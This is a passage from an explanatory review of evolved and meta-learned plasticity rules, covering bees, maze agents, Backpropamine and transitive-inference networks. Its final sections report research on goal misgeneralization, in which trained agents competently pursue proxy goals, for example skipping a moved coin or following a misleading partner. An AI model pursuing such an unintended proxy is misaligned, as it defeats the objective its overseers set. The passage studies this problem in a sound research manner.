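A was strongly negative in all five successful runs, so C − A is positive and the weight moves toward R. If we ignore D − B and set η(C − A) to 0.8, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.66 after a flower with 0.7 microliters of nectar, then drops to 0.13 after an empty one. The weight is a running estimate of the nectar in flowers of that color, and the rule is a form of the delta rule, with nectar in place of a teacher's answer.

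The sign of A has the same role as g in the example with the lights. If C − A had been negative with the same magnitude, the flower with nectar would have lowered the weight from 0.5 to 0.34, and an empty flower would have raised it to 0.9. A bee with this rule would learn to avoid nectar. The first generation had both positive and negative values of A, so selection made nectar attractive.

A positive D raises the weight of the color the bee did not choose, so the bee keeps trying both colors, while a negative D makes it settle on one. Successful runs produced bees that differed in how much they explored.

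Although the bees had a nectar sensor, in five of the ten runs they evolved only to avoid landing on bare ground, and never to choose flowers by their nectar. Choosing by nectar required eight genes to take suitable values almost at once, and bees with suitable values for six or seven of them still failed.

### Risk aversion as a side effect

The successful bees also preferred constant rewards to variable ones, although Niv and colleagues had not selected for this preference. The researchers tested 200 evolved bees on two flower colors with the same average nectar. One color always held 0.5 microliters, and the other held 1 microliter in half its flowers and nothing in the rest. The bees consistently preferred the constant color. Living bumblebees do the same. In an experiment by the biologist Leslie Real, they made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microliters, rather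 than to flowers of which a third held 6 microliters and the rest none.

The bees might have preferred the constant color because it had also been the richer one during evolution. To check, Niv and colleagues evolved new populations in a world where both colors were constant, one with 0.8 microliters and the other with 0.3. These bees too preferred the constant color when they first met variable flowers.

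The bees develop this preference because they learn fast. One empty flower reduces the estimate for its color almost to zero. The bee then avoids that color and, like the animal that stays away from a light, gets no new information about it. Suppose, as a simplification, that a bee remembers only its last visit to the variable color and chooses the color with the higher estimate 90% of the time. After a full flower, it favors the variable color, and its chance of finding an empty one on each flight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. After an empty flower, it favors the other color, and its chance of finding a full variable flower is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In the long run, it therefore favors the variable color only a tenth of the time and makes just 18% of its visits there.

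Niv and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, risk aversion appears at any learning rate above zero and grows as the rate increases. Researchers had usually explained risk aversion by assuming that each additional unit of reward is worth less to the animal than the one before. The simulated bees don't value reward this way, so learning alone can produce risk aversion.

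The preference didn't reduce the bees' nectar intake in the test, but it could elsewhere. If the full flowers in the simplified calculation held 1.2 microliters, the variable color would average 0.6 microliters per flower, against 0.5 for the other, and the bee would still make only 18% of its visits to the variable color. Another habit does reduce the bees' intake. When both colors offered 1 microliter but with different probabilities, the bees divided their visits roughly in proportion to those probabilities. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, a bee that did this would average 0.67 microliters per visit, while one that always chose the better color would average 0.8. Evolution selected these bees only for nectar, and produced a fast learning rule that suits a changing world but sometimes leads them to collect less nectar than they could.

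### Neurons that control plasticity

Niv and colleagues designed the bee's circuit, and genes could only switch parts of it on or off and adjust its numbers. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, let evolution build the circuit from two types of neuron. Standard neurons pass on activity in the usual way, while modulatory neurons affect only plasticity. A neuron j adds up its modulatory inputs to get its own m_j, and the connections it receives from standard neurons change by

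Δw = tanh(m_j/2)·η(A·o_i·o_j + B·o_i + C·o_j + D)

This is the ABCD rule with a multiplier between −1 and 1. Each neuron has its own multiplier, so one part of the network can learn while the rest stays unchanged.

The agents had to find rewards in a T-shaped maze. On each of 100 trips, an agent drove to the end of one arm, collected a reward of 1 or 0.2 depending on the arm, and returned home. The large reward switched arms about halfway through the trips. A harder version had two junctions in a row, leading to four possible ends, and lasted 200 trips. The network sensed junctions, maze ends, home and the reward the agent had just collected. Evolution could add, copy and delete neurons of both types, and could connect the reward sensor to either type or leave it unconnected.

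Soltoggio and colleagues ran evolution 50 times for each of three kinds of network: fixed, plastic with a constant multiplier, and plastic with modulatory neurons. In the simple maze, both kinds of plastic network collected far more reward than the fixed ones, and modulation added only a little. In the maze with four ends, the networks with modulatory neurons came close to the maximum and outperformed the other plastic networks by a clear margin. The best agents tried one end after another until they found the large reward, kept returning to it, and began searching again when it moved. Fixed networks could in principle store the location in their circulating activity, but such solutions were harder to evolve.

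The researchers then let evolution continue without adding or copying neurons, so that networks could only lose them. Modulatory neurons disappeared from networks where they had no effect on plasticity, but about two per network remained where they affected it. The researchers also switched off modulation in successful networks. The agents still drove along corridors and turned at junctions, but most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was. They generally did worse than plastic networks that had evolved without modulation, which shows that the successful networks had come to depend on it. In one network that solved the harder maze, A, B and D were all zero, so its weights changed without any Hebbian term, according to only the receiving neuron's activity and the modulatory signal.

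Soltoggio and colleagues did not determine how the reward reading affects the modulatory neurons. The successful networks varied widely in wiring and learning rules, and the researchers found no common design to explain their performance.

### Signals that a network learns to compute

Evolution had produced only small networks with neuromodulation. In *Backpropamine*, Miconi and three co-authors trained much larger ones by gradient descent. They extended differentiable plasticity by letting an extra output of the network, M(t), replace the constant learning rate in the formula for the Hebbian trace:

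Hebb(t+1) = Hebb(t) + M(t)·x_i·x_j

A limit keeps the trace between −1 and 1. In tasks with rewards, the network receives the latest reward as an input, and gradient descent determines how M responds to it and to the other inputs.

Rewards often arrive some time after the action that earned them. By then, the neurons responsible may be silent, and this formula would change the wrong connections. A second version of the network therefore keeps an eligibility trace, E, a short-lived record of joint activity:

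E(t+1) = (1 − η)·E(t) + η·x_i·x_j

Hebb(t+1) = Hebb(t) + M(t)·E(t)

Suppose η is 0.5, and two neurons are fully active for one step and then become inactive. The eligibility trace rises to 0.5, then fades to 0.25 and 0.125. If M becomes 1 at that point, the Hebbian trace rises by 0.125, even though both neurons have been inactive for two steps. If M stays at zero, the eligibility trace fades and the connection doesn't change. The design follows animal experiments in which recent activity changed connections only if dopamine arrived within about a second.

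In the first test, each life brings four new random patterns, one of which is the target. The network sees two of them in a row and has to say whether the target was among them. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and each life allows about 15 attempts. Networks with M learned the task, while plastic networks without M and networks without plasticity failed. When the same four simple patterns appeared in every life, plastic networks without M also succeeded, though more slowly. The researchers suggest that modulation helps most when a network has to memorize unfamiliar patterns while finding out which one brings a reward. Networks with M also collected more reward than other plastic networks in the hidden-reward maze from 2018.

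The gains in language modeling were statistically significant but small. Miconi and his colleagues added plastic connections to LSTMs that predict the next word, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network chooses among. An ordinary LSTM scored 104.3. Plasticity lowered this to 103.8, adding M lowered it to 102.7, and adding eligibility traces lowered it to 102.5. This task has no reward during the network's lifetime, so neuromodulation can regulate what a network stores without signaling whether anything is good or bad.

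Even in a task with rewards, M is hard to interpret. When the researchers plotted it for several successful networks, one tended to make M negative after a reward and positive after a penalty, while another tended to do the opposite. In two others, M rose sharply and then fell sharply after feedback. Either sign can work because the plastic part of a connection's strength is its Hebbian trace times the plasticity coefficient α. Reversing the sign of M reverses the sign of the trace, and reversing the sign of α as well restores the original strength. A network that responds to a reward with M = −1 can therefore learn exactly what another learns with M = +1. To find out what such a network treats as good, researchers have to check which behavior its weight changes make more likely, not just the value of M.

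### Three-factor rules since 2025

Recent studies have searched for three-factor rules that let recurrent networks learn from delayed reward. Engineers usually train these networks with backpropagation, which is not local. Maoutsa (2025), in *Meta-learning three-factor plasticity rules for structured credit assignment with sparse feedback*, instead uses meta-learning to find local rules that work when feedback is rare and late. *Discovering neo-Hebbian plasticity rules for reward-driven training of RNNs* (2025) describes a similar search that finds families of such rules. In both studies, the task supplies the reward, so the search is over how a network should use feedback, not what should count as good. The same was true of the search by Yaman and colleagues.

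Networks that compute their own modulatory signal have also reached transformers. In the small transformers that Chaudhary trained, a learned factor η(t) sets how much the plastic weights change at each step:

w(t+1) = (1 − η(t))·w(t) + η(t)·α·p·q

Here p is the sending neuron's activity and q is the receiving neuron's. At η(t) = 0, the connection keeps its old content, and at 0.5, new activity replaces half of it. In Chaudhary's formula, η(t) is never negative, so it can control when the network stores something but, unlike M, can't reverse learning after a bad outcome. In the 2026 ranking networks of Levine and colleagues, by contrast, the learned signal depends on whether an answer was right or wrong.

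### Inheriting the evaluation itself

Yaman and colleagues' evolved rule determines only how an agent learns. In the bees, the maze agents and the *Backpropamine* networks that receive rewards, the outer optimizer also determines how outcomes change the weights, so it shapes what the agent learns to seek. These experiments make this easy because the agent can sense the quantity that the outer optimizer scores. Nectar, for example, is both the bee's input and its fitness. An animal has no sensor for the number of its descendants, so evolution can only make it evaluate outcomes by things it can sense.

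David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this situation in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their agents live in a world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid, and they reproduce if they gather enough energy. Each agent inherits two neural networks. An action network chooses its movements, and its weights change during life. An evaluation network scores the agent's current situation, and its weights stay fixed. If the score rises after a movement, the agent treats this as a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the movement, while a fall acts as a punishment. For example, if a plant comes closer and the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent learns to make the same movement in that situation, although it has not yet eaten anything and no outside teacher has rewarded it. Mutations to the evaluation network can therefore change what the agent's descendants learn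 to pursue without changing the learning rule. Populations with both evolution and learning survived longer than those with only one of them.

An evaluation that favors the individual's comfort can work against reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning during life counteracted evolution in their simulated population. They removed this effect by giving the agents a fixed reward for mating, which they compared to pleasure. With that reward, learning kept agents alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

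Later researchers have evolved evaluations for other kinds of learner. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Pedersen optimized a network to supply the reward signal for a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent maintained its performance in new circumstances by continuing to learn from this signal. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulation without a fitness formula. Only survival determines success, and the rewards that guide learning evolve along with the agents.

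Selection does not necessarily keep an inherited evaluation accurate. In one of Ackley and Littman's populations, the agents were born with action networks that avoided carnivores well, but their evaluation networks had become poor at teaching that skill. Ackley and Littman concluded that the inborn skill had shielded the faulty evaluation from selection, since agents that flee carnivores from birth don't need to learn to. The fault would start to matter for survival if the carnivores changed and the agents had to learn a new way to escape, because their evaluations would then reinforce the wrong response.

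## Learning tasks the outer optimizer never posed

An agent can learn to solve a problem its ancestors never faced only if its inherited learning rule works on tasks other than the ones that shaped it. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) evolved a learning rule on some tasks and then tested it on others. How well the rule worked on the new tasks depended on how many tasks he had used to evolve it.

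### One rule, thirty tasks

Chalmers's networks have two to seven inputs, each connected directly to a single output. In each task, a network is given a list of input patterns, must output 0 or 1 for each, and receives the right answer after every attempt. One task is to detect whether the fifth input is on, and another is to pick out one particular pattern among twelve. Every task is linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to solve it.

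A single formula changes all the connections:

Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

Here w is the current weight, a is the input's activity, o is the output and t is the right answer. Evolution sets the ten coefficients k₁ to k₁₀ and the overall scale k₀, which together take up 35 bits. Chalmers evolved populations of 40 such rules for 1,000 generations. To score a rule, he applied it to 20 tasks, starting each time from random weights and going through the patterns ten times. The score was 100% minus the average remaining error, so a rule that taught the network nothing scored about 50%.

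The best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3%. Two of them were versions of the delta rule, Δw = η·a(t − o), and two more were close relatives. One relative, Δw = 8(a − 0.5)(t − o), also adjusts the connections from inactive inputs, in the opposite direction. It scored 98.3%, slightly more than the better delta rule, which scored 98.0%. Chalmers had chosen a formula that could express the delta rule because researchers already knew that the rule worked for this kind of network.

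The rules averaged 91.9% on ten tasks that had played no part in evolution, almost the same as before. Chalmers then repeated the experiment with fewer tasks. The evolved rules still scored about 90% on the tasks they had evolved on, even when there was only one. But rules evolved on a single task averaged 53% on new tasks. The gap between scores on evolved and new tasks shrank as he added tasks, and almost disappeared at about ten.

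A 35-bit rule can be specific to one task, even though it is too small to hold a list of weights and treats every input alike. For example, the hypothetical rule Δw = −a weakens every connection from an active input until the output is close to 0 for every pattern. In the task of picking out one pattern among twelve, 0 is the right answer eleven times, so this rule would score about 92% without using the right answers. In another of Chalmers's tasks, the answer is 1 for eight of the twelve patterns, so the same rule would score about 33%.

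When a rule evolves on a single task, Chalmers describes the result as "a task-specific developmental process for an innate capacity". Even a rule shared by every connection can therefore encode a fixed behavior, much as a separate rule for each connection can store a fixed weight. When a rule evolves on several tasks that call for different answers, it has to use the teaching signal to do well on all of them.

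### Four lights and four levers

Chalmers's networks receive the right answer after every attempt, whereas an agent that learns from reward finds out only whether its choice was good. Soltoggio and colleagues' T-shaped mazes don't show how generally such agents can learn. Tonelli and Mouret (2011) point out in *On the Relationships between Synaptic Plasticity and Generative Systems* that a successful agent's ancestors had already met the reward in every possible place. Evolution may therefore have built a network that just switches between ready-made behaviors.

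Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, tested whether evolved networks could learn tasks that evolution never posed. They used a simulated Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal learns which lever to press when a light comes on. There are four lights and four levers. Each light has one correct lever, and several lights can share a lever, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of associations. Evolution used only a few of these sets, chosen at random and fixed throughout a run. Tonelli and Mouret then tested the best network on all 256.

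For each set, the network starts with random plastic weights and gets 90 trials. In each trial, a light comes on and the network picks a lever, with some randomness so that it tries alternatives. It then receives a positive or negative reward and a copy of its own choice. As in the maze agents, modulatory neurons control plasticity. A solution needs a link from the reward to a modulatory neuron, a way to limit weight changes to the lever just pressed, and plastic connections from lights to levers.

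The researchers compared three encodings, or ways for genes to describe a network. The direct encoding lists every neuron and connection separately. The map-based encoding describes groups of identical neurons and connects one group to another either one to one or one to all, with the same strength for every connection between the two groups. The third, called HNN, is a simplified version of HyperNEAT. It gives each neuron a position in space, and a small evolved function computes each connection from the positions of its two neurons, which makes symmetrical and repeating patterns likely.

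| Encoding | Networks with at least one symmetry | Learning across all 256 sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 20% with one training set, 60–70% with more than six | Improves steadily with more training sets; needs at least six to match the map-based encoding with two |
| HNN | 80–100% | Between the other two |
| Map-based | 100% | Best for a given number of training sets |

These results cover only networks that had learned their training sets perfectly, so the differences between encodings reflect how well the learning carried over to other sets. This carry-over matters because the number of possible sets grows very fast. With ten lights and ten levers there would be ten billion, and evolution could never try more than a tiny share of them.

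### Why regular wiring helps

The box has 16 possible pairs of a light and a lever. If evolution uses two sets with no pair in common, they cover eight pairs, two levers for each light. A directly encoded network needs working connections only for those eight, and if it had no others, it could learn just 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 sets. In a regular network, one description can produce all 16 connections, all controlled by the reward. If the arrangement works for one light and one lever, it works for the rest, including pairs that evolution never tested. Tonelli and Mouret had predicted this in 2011, writing that a regular network could "propagate" a learning structure that the fitness score had required only once.

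They measured regularity by counting the ways to swap neurons without changing a network's wiring. A circuit repeated four times, for example, allows 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements. Even among directly encoded networks, those with more symmetries learned more of the 256 sets. This suggests that regularity itself helps, rather than some other feature of the map-based encoding. But the comparison appears to pool networks evolved on different numbers of sets, and using more sets made the networks both more symmetrical and better at learning.

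There were exceptions. One directly encoded network had few symmetries but learned well, because a single modulatory neuron controlled all its plastic connections. One HNN network had many symmetries but learned poorly, because its repeated parts were in the wrong places.

The map-based encoding also benefits from assuming that all lights and all levers are interchangeable, which is true in this task. If one light required a different kind of response, treating every neuron in a group alike would be a handicap. Tonelli and Mouret make a similar point about convolutional networks, which are easier to train on images because of their repeated filters but can't learn from data that don't resemble images. They could not try larger versions of the box because the experiments already took too much computing time.

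### A task of a different kind

In the Skinner box, the correct lever for each light stays the same for an agent's whole life. Other tasks require an agent to remember something new in every trial. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) evolved networks that see two signals, one after the other, and then answer 0 or 1. Each signal is 0 or 1, and a task assigns a correct answer to each of the four possible pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks.

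Miconi held out the task of saying whether the two signals were the same, which neuroscientists use with animals and call delayed match to sample. He also held out the opposite task, because a network that had evolved on it would only have to reverse its answers. The other 14 tasks are all linearly separable, like those of Chalmers, but these two are not. A weighted sum can detect that both signals are 1, but not that they are equal. The test task therefore required a kind of processing that none of the training tasks required.

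The network has 70 neurons, each connected to all the others, and its connections have fixed and plastic parts, as in differentiable plasticity. Miconi chose the learning rule himself. From time to time, the computer nudges a neuron's activity up or down at random. Each connection keeps a fading record, H, of the nudge multiplied by the sending neuron's activity, and at the end of the trial its plastic part changes by

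ΔP = −η · error · H

Suppose the sending neuron's activity is 1, η is 0.03, and there is no fading. In one trial, a nudge raises the receiving neuron's activity by 0.5 and the error is 0.8, so the connection changes by −0.012. In another, a nudge lowers the activity by 0.5 and the error is 0.2, so the connection changes by +0.003. Over the two trials, the connection weakens by 0.009. This makes the receiving neuron less active, as it was in the trial with the smaller error.

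Each life consists of 400 trials of one task, and only the error in the last 100 trials counts toward selection. A life lasts 20,000 timesteps, which Miconi considered too long for backpropagation, so he used an evolution strategy with 500 networks per generation. After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn the held-out task during a life. Networks with the same learning rule but random inherited weights learned little, so the rule alone was not enough.

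Plasticity was also necessary. Miconi evolved networks whose connections could not change, and they failed on both the training tasks and an easier held-out task. These networks still received the error as an input and could in principle have stored what they learned in their recurrent activity. Miconi attributes their failure to the small size of the network and the large number of tasks.

To find out what evolution had contributed, Miconi trained simple classifiers to detect from the neurons' activity whether the two signals matched. The classifiers worked reliably only in evolved networks, where they succeeded even in the first trial of a life, before any learning. In one typical run, the plastic parts stayed within 0.11 of zero, while the inherited weights ranged from −1.60 to 1.77. The inherited wiring seems to combine the two signals in many ways, including one that no training task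 required, and learning then links the useful combination to the answer.

Miconi acknowledges that tasks with such simple signals arguably involve "learning to memorize" more than learning to learn. Each network also learned only one task in its lifetime, so the experiment did not test whether learning a second task would erase the first.

### Working out a ranking from neighboring pairs

Levine and colleagues' AutoHebb ranking networks perform transitive inference. In this task, a learner finds out that A ranks above B and B above C, and has to conclude that A ranks above C. People and many other animals can do this.

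After 20 comparisons between neighbors in a ranking of eight items, A to H, the researchers test the networks on other pairs, such as B and E. They leave A and H out of the main score because A wins every comparison and H loses every one, so a network could get those pairs right without learning the ranking. Each item in between beats one neighbor and loses to the other, so counting its wins doesn't reveal its place.

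During the comparisons, a separate control network determines how much the main network learns. It computes the signal m in a three-factor rule from the feedback (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and the activity of the main network's last hidden layer. Because m depends on this activity as well as the feedback, it can differ between two correct answers. A second version of AutoHebb has two control networks, each with its own signal and set of plastic weights.

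To find out how the networks represent a ranking, Levine and colleagues removed parts until they reached the simplest network that still worked. Its single layer of plastic weights in effect gives each item a score, and the network compares two items by subtracting one score from the other. In their simplified version of this network, the scores change only after a mistake. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, their scores start at 0, 0.10 and 0.05, and each mistake shifts both scores by 0.7 times the difference between them. The network first compares A with B and wrongly ranks B higher, so A rises to 0.07 and B falls to 0.03. It then compares B with C and wrongly ranks C higher, so B rises to 0.044 and C falls to 0.036. The network would have ranked C above A at the start, but it now ranks A above C without ever having compared them.

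The outer objective included this ability to infer the untested pairs. In every training episode, about three-quarters of the test comparisons involved items that were not neighbors, and errors on inferred pairs counted three times as much. Although each life brought new items, gradient descent had selected the inherited weights for this kind of inference. Tests that had no counterpart in training provide better evidence of general learning.

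In one of these, a network first learned two separate rankings of four items, A to D and E to H. It then had to merge the two lists after four trials that showed only that D ranks above E. The version with two signals was right on 97.6% of the pairs that spanned the lists, again leaving out the end items. The simplest network that could do this needed plastic weights in two layers, one to record which items had appeared together and the other to record how earlier comparisons turned out. Learning about D and E can therefore also change the network's ranking of items not shown in those trials.

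In another test, the researchers showed the pair D and E 100 more times after the network had learned the ranking. Such repetition can distort what a learner knows about other pairs. Two other meta-learned systems, OML and ANML, fell to chance on some pairs, but AutoHebb changed little. Its learning signal dropped to zero after about 20 repetitions, which stopped further changes. Animals also keep their knowledge of a ranking after this kind of repetition.

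### Which components matter

Levine and colleagues also tested grouping, in which a network learns that A belongs with B and B with C, and must infer that A belongs with C. In a linked version, a new item appears with only one member of a group, and the network must place it correctly relative to all the other items. Neither linked task was part of the networks' training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on inferred pairs, where guessing gives 50.

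| Learner | Hebbian plasticity | Learned control signal | Ranking | Linked rankings | Grouping | Linked groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoHebb, two signals | Yes | Yes | 98.6 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 87.2 |
| AutoHebb, one signal | Yes | Yes | 90.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 | 89.2 |
| ABCD rule | Yes | No | 87.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 68.4 |
| Hebbian rule with A only | Yes | No | 76.5 | 78.7 | 71.7 | 62.1 |
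| FLP | Yes | No | 84.5 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| ANML | No | Yes | 70.2 | 60.1 | 83.1 | 77.6 |
| MAML | No | No | 69.7 | 62.1 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

All these learners have an outer optimizer, but they differ in what they do during life. Levine and colleagues treat the comparison as a substitute for removing AutoHebb's components one at a time. They conclude that consistently good results require outer optimization, Hebbian plasticity and a learned signal that controls that plasticity.

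The evidence that the control signal helps varies by task. On ranking, the ABCD rule scores within three points of the one-signal version of AutoHebb, a difference inside the margin of error. On linked groups, the ABCD rule scores 68.4 and the one-signal version scores 89.2. The evidence that Hebbian plasticity helps is less direct, because ANML and MAML differ from AutoHebb in several ways at once.

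### Natural selection as a learner that can overfit

A machine-learning model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new examples of the same kind. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue that natural selection can overfit to past environments in the same way.

In one simulation, gene networks that develop into insect-like bodies evolved under selection. Each body has four parts, such as antennae and forewings, and each part has two useful forms. Selection favored three body patterns in turn, from a family of eight. At first, the networks got better at producing all eight. Later, they kept improving on those three but became less likely to produce the other five.

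The networks failed to produce the whole family no matter how often the environment switched. When it switched very quickly, evolution settled on one compromise body that matched none of the three patterns. When it switched very slowly, evolution specialized in the first pattern.

Kouvaris and colleagues then tried methods that engineers use against overfitting. Adding random noise to the selection target delayed the decline, and a penalty on strong interactions between genes prevented it. A penalty that favored fewer interactions worked best. With it, the evolved networks produced all eight patterns after selection for only three. When the penalty was too high, evolution learned nothing useful from the past environments.

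These simulations concern body patterns, but the experiments on learning rules fit the same account. The rules that Chalmers evolved on one task scored about 90% on that task and 53% on others, which is overfitting by the outer optimizer. Adding tasks reduces the overfitting by giving the optimizer more training examples. Restricting what the optimizer can specify, as the map-based encoding did, also helps. Wang and colleagues' compact rules transferred better, which is consistent with this.

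The two studies seem to disagree about penalizing connections. Tonelli and Mouret argue that flexible learning requires connections with no immediate use, which a penalty on connections would tend to remove, whereas Kouvaris and colleagues found that such a penalty improved generalization. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the insect simulation, the four body parts vary independently, so links between them reflect coincidences in the three past patterns, and removing them helps. In the Skinner box, any light may have to be paired with any lever, so a new task will use the connections that earlier tasks left untested. Simplicity helps when it matches the structure that old and new tasks share, but the outer optimizer has only the old tasks to work from, and they don't determine what the new ones will share with them.

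### How new the tasks were

Most of these agents learned new content in a familiar format: different answers to input patterns, different levers for the same lights, or a new order of unfamiliar items. The walking robots instead kept the same task but had to perform it with unfamiliar injuries.

Networks could handle somewhat larger versions of a task than those they were trained on, but did worse as the size increased further. Levine and colleagues trained AutoHebb on rankings of eight items. With 14 items it still did better than chance on every inferred pair, but with 20 it was at chance on some. In the grouping task, networks trained on groups of three could handle groups of four but had trouble with larger ones.

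There is much less evidence about new kinds of task. The best example is Miconi's held-out task, which needed a comparison that no training task had required but used the same two signals, timing and two answers. Levine and colleagues trained separate AutoHebb networks for ranking and grouping. To get one network to learn both in the same life, they trained it on episodes that contained both. When ranking came first, the version with two signals scored 87.7% on ranking and 77.2% on grouping. The version with one signal scored 70.0% and 56.7%, with large differences between its three runs.

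In all these experiments, the feedback also meant the same thing as it had during the outer optimization. Chalmers's networks always received the right answer, the agents in the Skinner box received their reward immediately after each choice, Miconi's networks received their error, and AutoHebb received a signal for right or wrong. These tests therefore show that an evolved or trained learner can use familiar feedback to master some unfamiliar tasks, but they provide no evidence about what it would learn if the feedback stopped tracking success.

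## Whether plastic agents pursue the outer objective in new conditions

In unfamiliar conditions, an agent may still score well on the outer objective. It may instead lose competence, for instance by getting stuck or wandering at random. Or it may stay competent but pursue something else, such as collecting worthless objects. Only this last outcome shows that the agent's goal diverges from the outer objective. A low score alone doesn't show this, because an agent that has lost its competence also scores badly.

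### Three learning rules with equal fitness

In an invented example, a simulated animal makes 100 trips in its life, following one of two scents on each trip. One scent leads to food, which is always red, and the other leads to gray stones. The scents swap roles at random between lives, so each animal has to learn which one to follow. Each scent has a weight that starts at zero. The animal first tries each scent five times, and after each of these trips the weight of the chosen scent rises by 0.2 times m, the signal that controls learning. On the other 90 trips, it follows the scent with the larger weight, or picks at random if the weights are equal.

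Suppose three animals inherit different versions of m. In the first, m is 1 when the animal gains energy. In the second, m is 1 when the object is red. In the third, m is 1 only when both are true. Otherwise, m is 0. During evolution, all three signals are 1 for food and 0 for stones. So after its first ten trips, each animal has a weight of 1.0 for the food scent and 0 for the other, and it collects 95 pieces of food in its life. Their fitness is equal, so selection can't favor one rule over another.

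Then the food turns blue, and worthless red objects take the place of the stones.

| What m responds to | Weight of the food scent | Weight of the red-object scent | Food collected | Red objects reached | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 1.0 | 0 | 95 | 5 | Still scores well |
| Redness | 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 95 | Competently pursues red objects |
| Energy and redness together | 0 | 0 | About 50 | About 50 | Learns nothing and picks at random |

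The animal that learns nothing gets ten times as much food as the one that learns to find red objects, so learning to pursue a different goal can reduce food intake more than failing to learn. Both animals get less food than before, but we need to count the red objects they find as well to see why. The animal that seeks red objects also isn't following a fixed habit, since its offspring will learn the new way to find them if the scents swap roles during their lives.

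### Goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers call the competent pursuit of an unintended goal "goal misgeneralization". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks with PPO and tested them without further training, so these agents were not plastic.

In their best-known experiment, an agent played a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skillfully reached the end, often skipping the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

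Another of their experiments resembles the example with red food. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, although training had rewarded color and shape equally.

The researchers also examined the coin-seeking agent's actor, which chooses its moves, and its critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns from these estimates during training. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 tests, leaving the place that the critic rated highest. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so an agent's internal evaluation may be a poor guide to its behavior, at least once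 the evaluation no longer trains the behavior.

To distinguish divergent goals from incompetence more formally, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed list of responses. In a simple grid, they calculated how surprising each path would be under each explanation, with lower scores meaning a better fit. An agent that went to the goal's old location scored 14.1 for a goal and 30 for fixed responses. One that had memorized a route and got lost scored 72 and 69. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition also requires the agent's reward to be low but doesn't specify how low.

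### When selection can miss a proxy

Later research examined how often the proxy and the objective must diverge during training for an optimizer to distinguish them. Suppose that one life in 100 had blue food and worthless red objects during evolution. The redness-driven animal would average 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 5 = 94.1 pieces of food, compared with 95 for the energy-driven one, a difference an imprecise optimizer could easily miss. At one life in ten, the redness-driven animal's average would drop to 86.

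Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that scores range from 0 to 1 and that training stops at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If pursuing the proxy lowers the score on the intended goal in at most a fraction ε of the training levels, training can stop at an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy. That agent loses at most 1 point in each of those levels, so its average loss is at most ε.

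The researchers also trained agents in three kinds of maze and scored each agent on both the true goal and the proxy. With ordinary training, agents in two of the mazes pursued the proxy until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of the training levels. In the third maze, about 1% was enough. The researchers then used methods that favor levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on levels where the goals require different behavior, so it trains on those levels more often. The strongest version worked at every rate they tested, down to one such level in 100,000, but it required knowing the best possible score for each level.

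Predicting which proxy an agent learns is harder. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colors, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. Each agent then chose between the objects in 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent, so a single ranking of the objects for each agent predicted its favorite in about 90% of pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than color, unlike in the choice between the gem and the line, where color mattered more. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the new target did not share the preferred feature.

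Irrelevant objects can also influence language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model navigated a grid that contained a key but no door, and the useless key still affected its route.

### Feedback that an agent can see but doesn't use

Agents that adapt during an episode are closer to plastic networks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that showed all three outcomes. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed each episode. During training, a computer-controlled partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared. With a reliable partner, the agent scored well. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it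 a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner competently and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

The agent received its latest reward as an input, so it could in principle have responded to losing points by exploring. Instead, it kept following its partner, which had usually been enough during training. Giving a network its reward as an input therefore doesn't ensure that the network will use it to correct its behavior.

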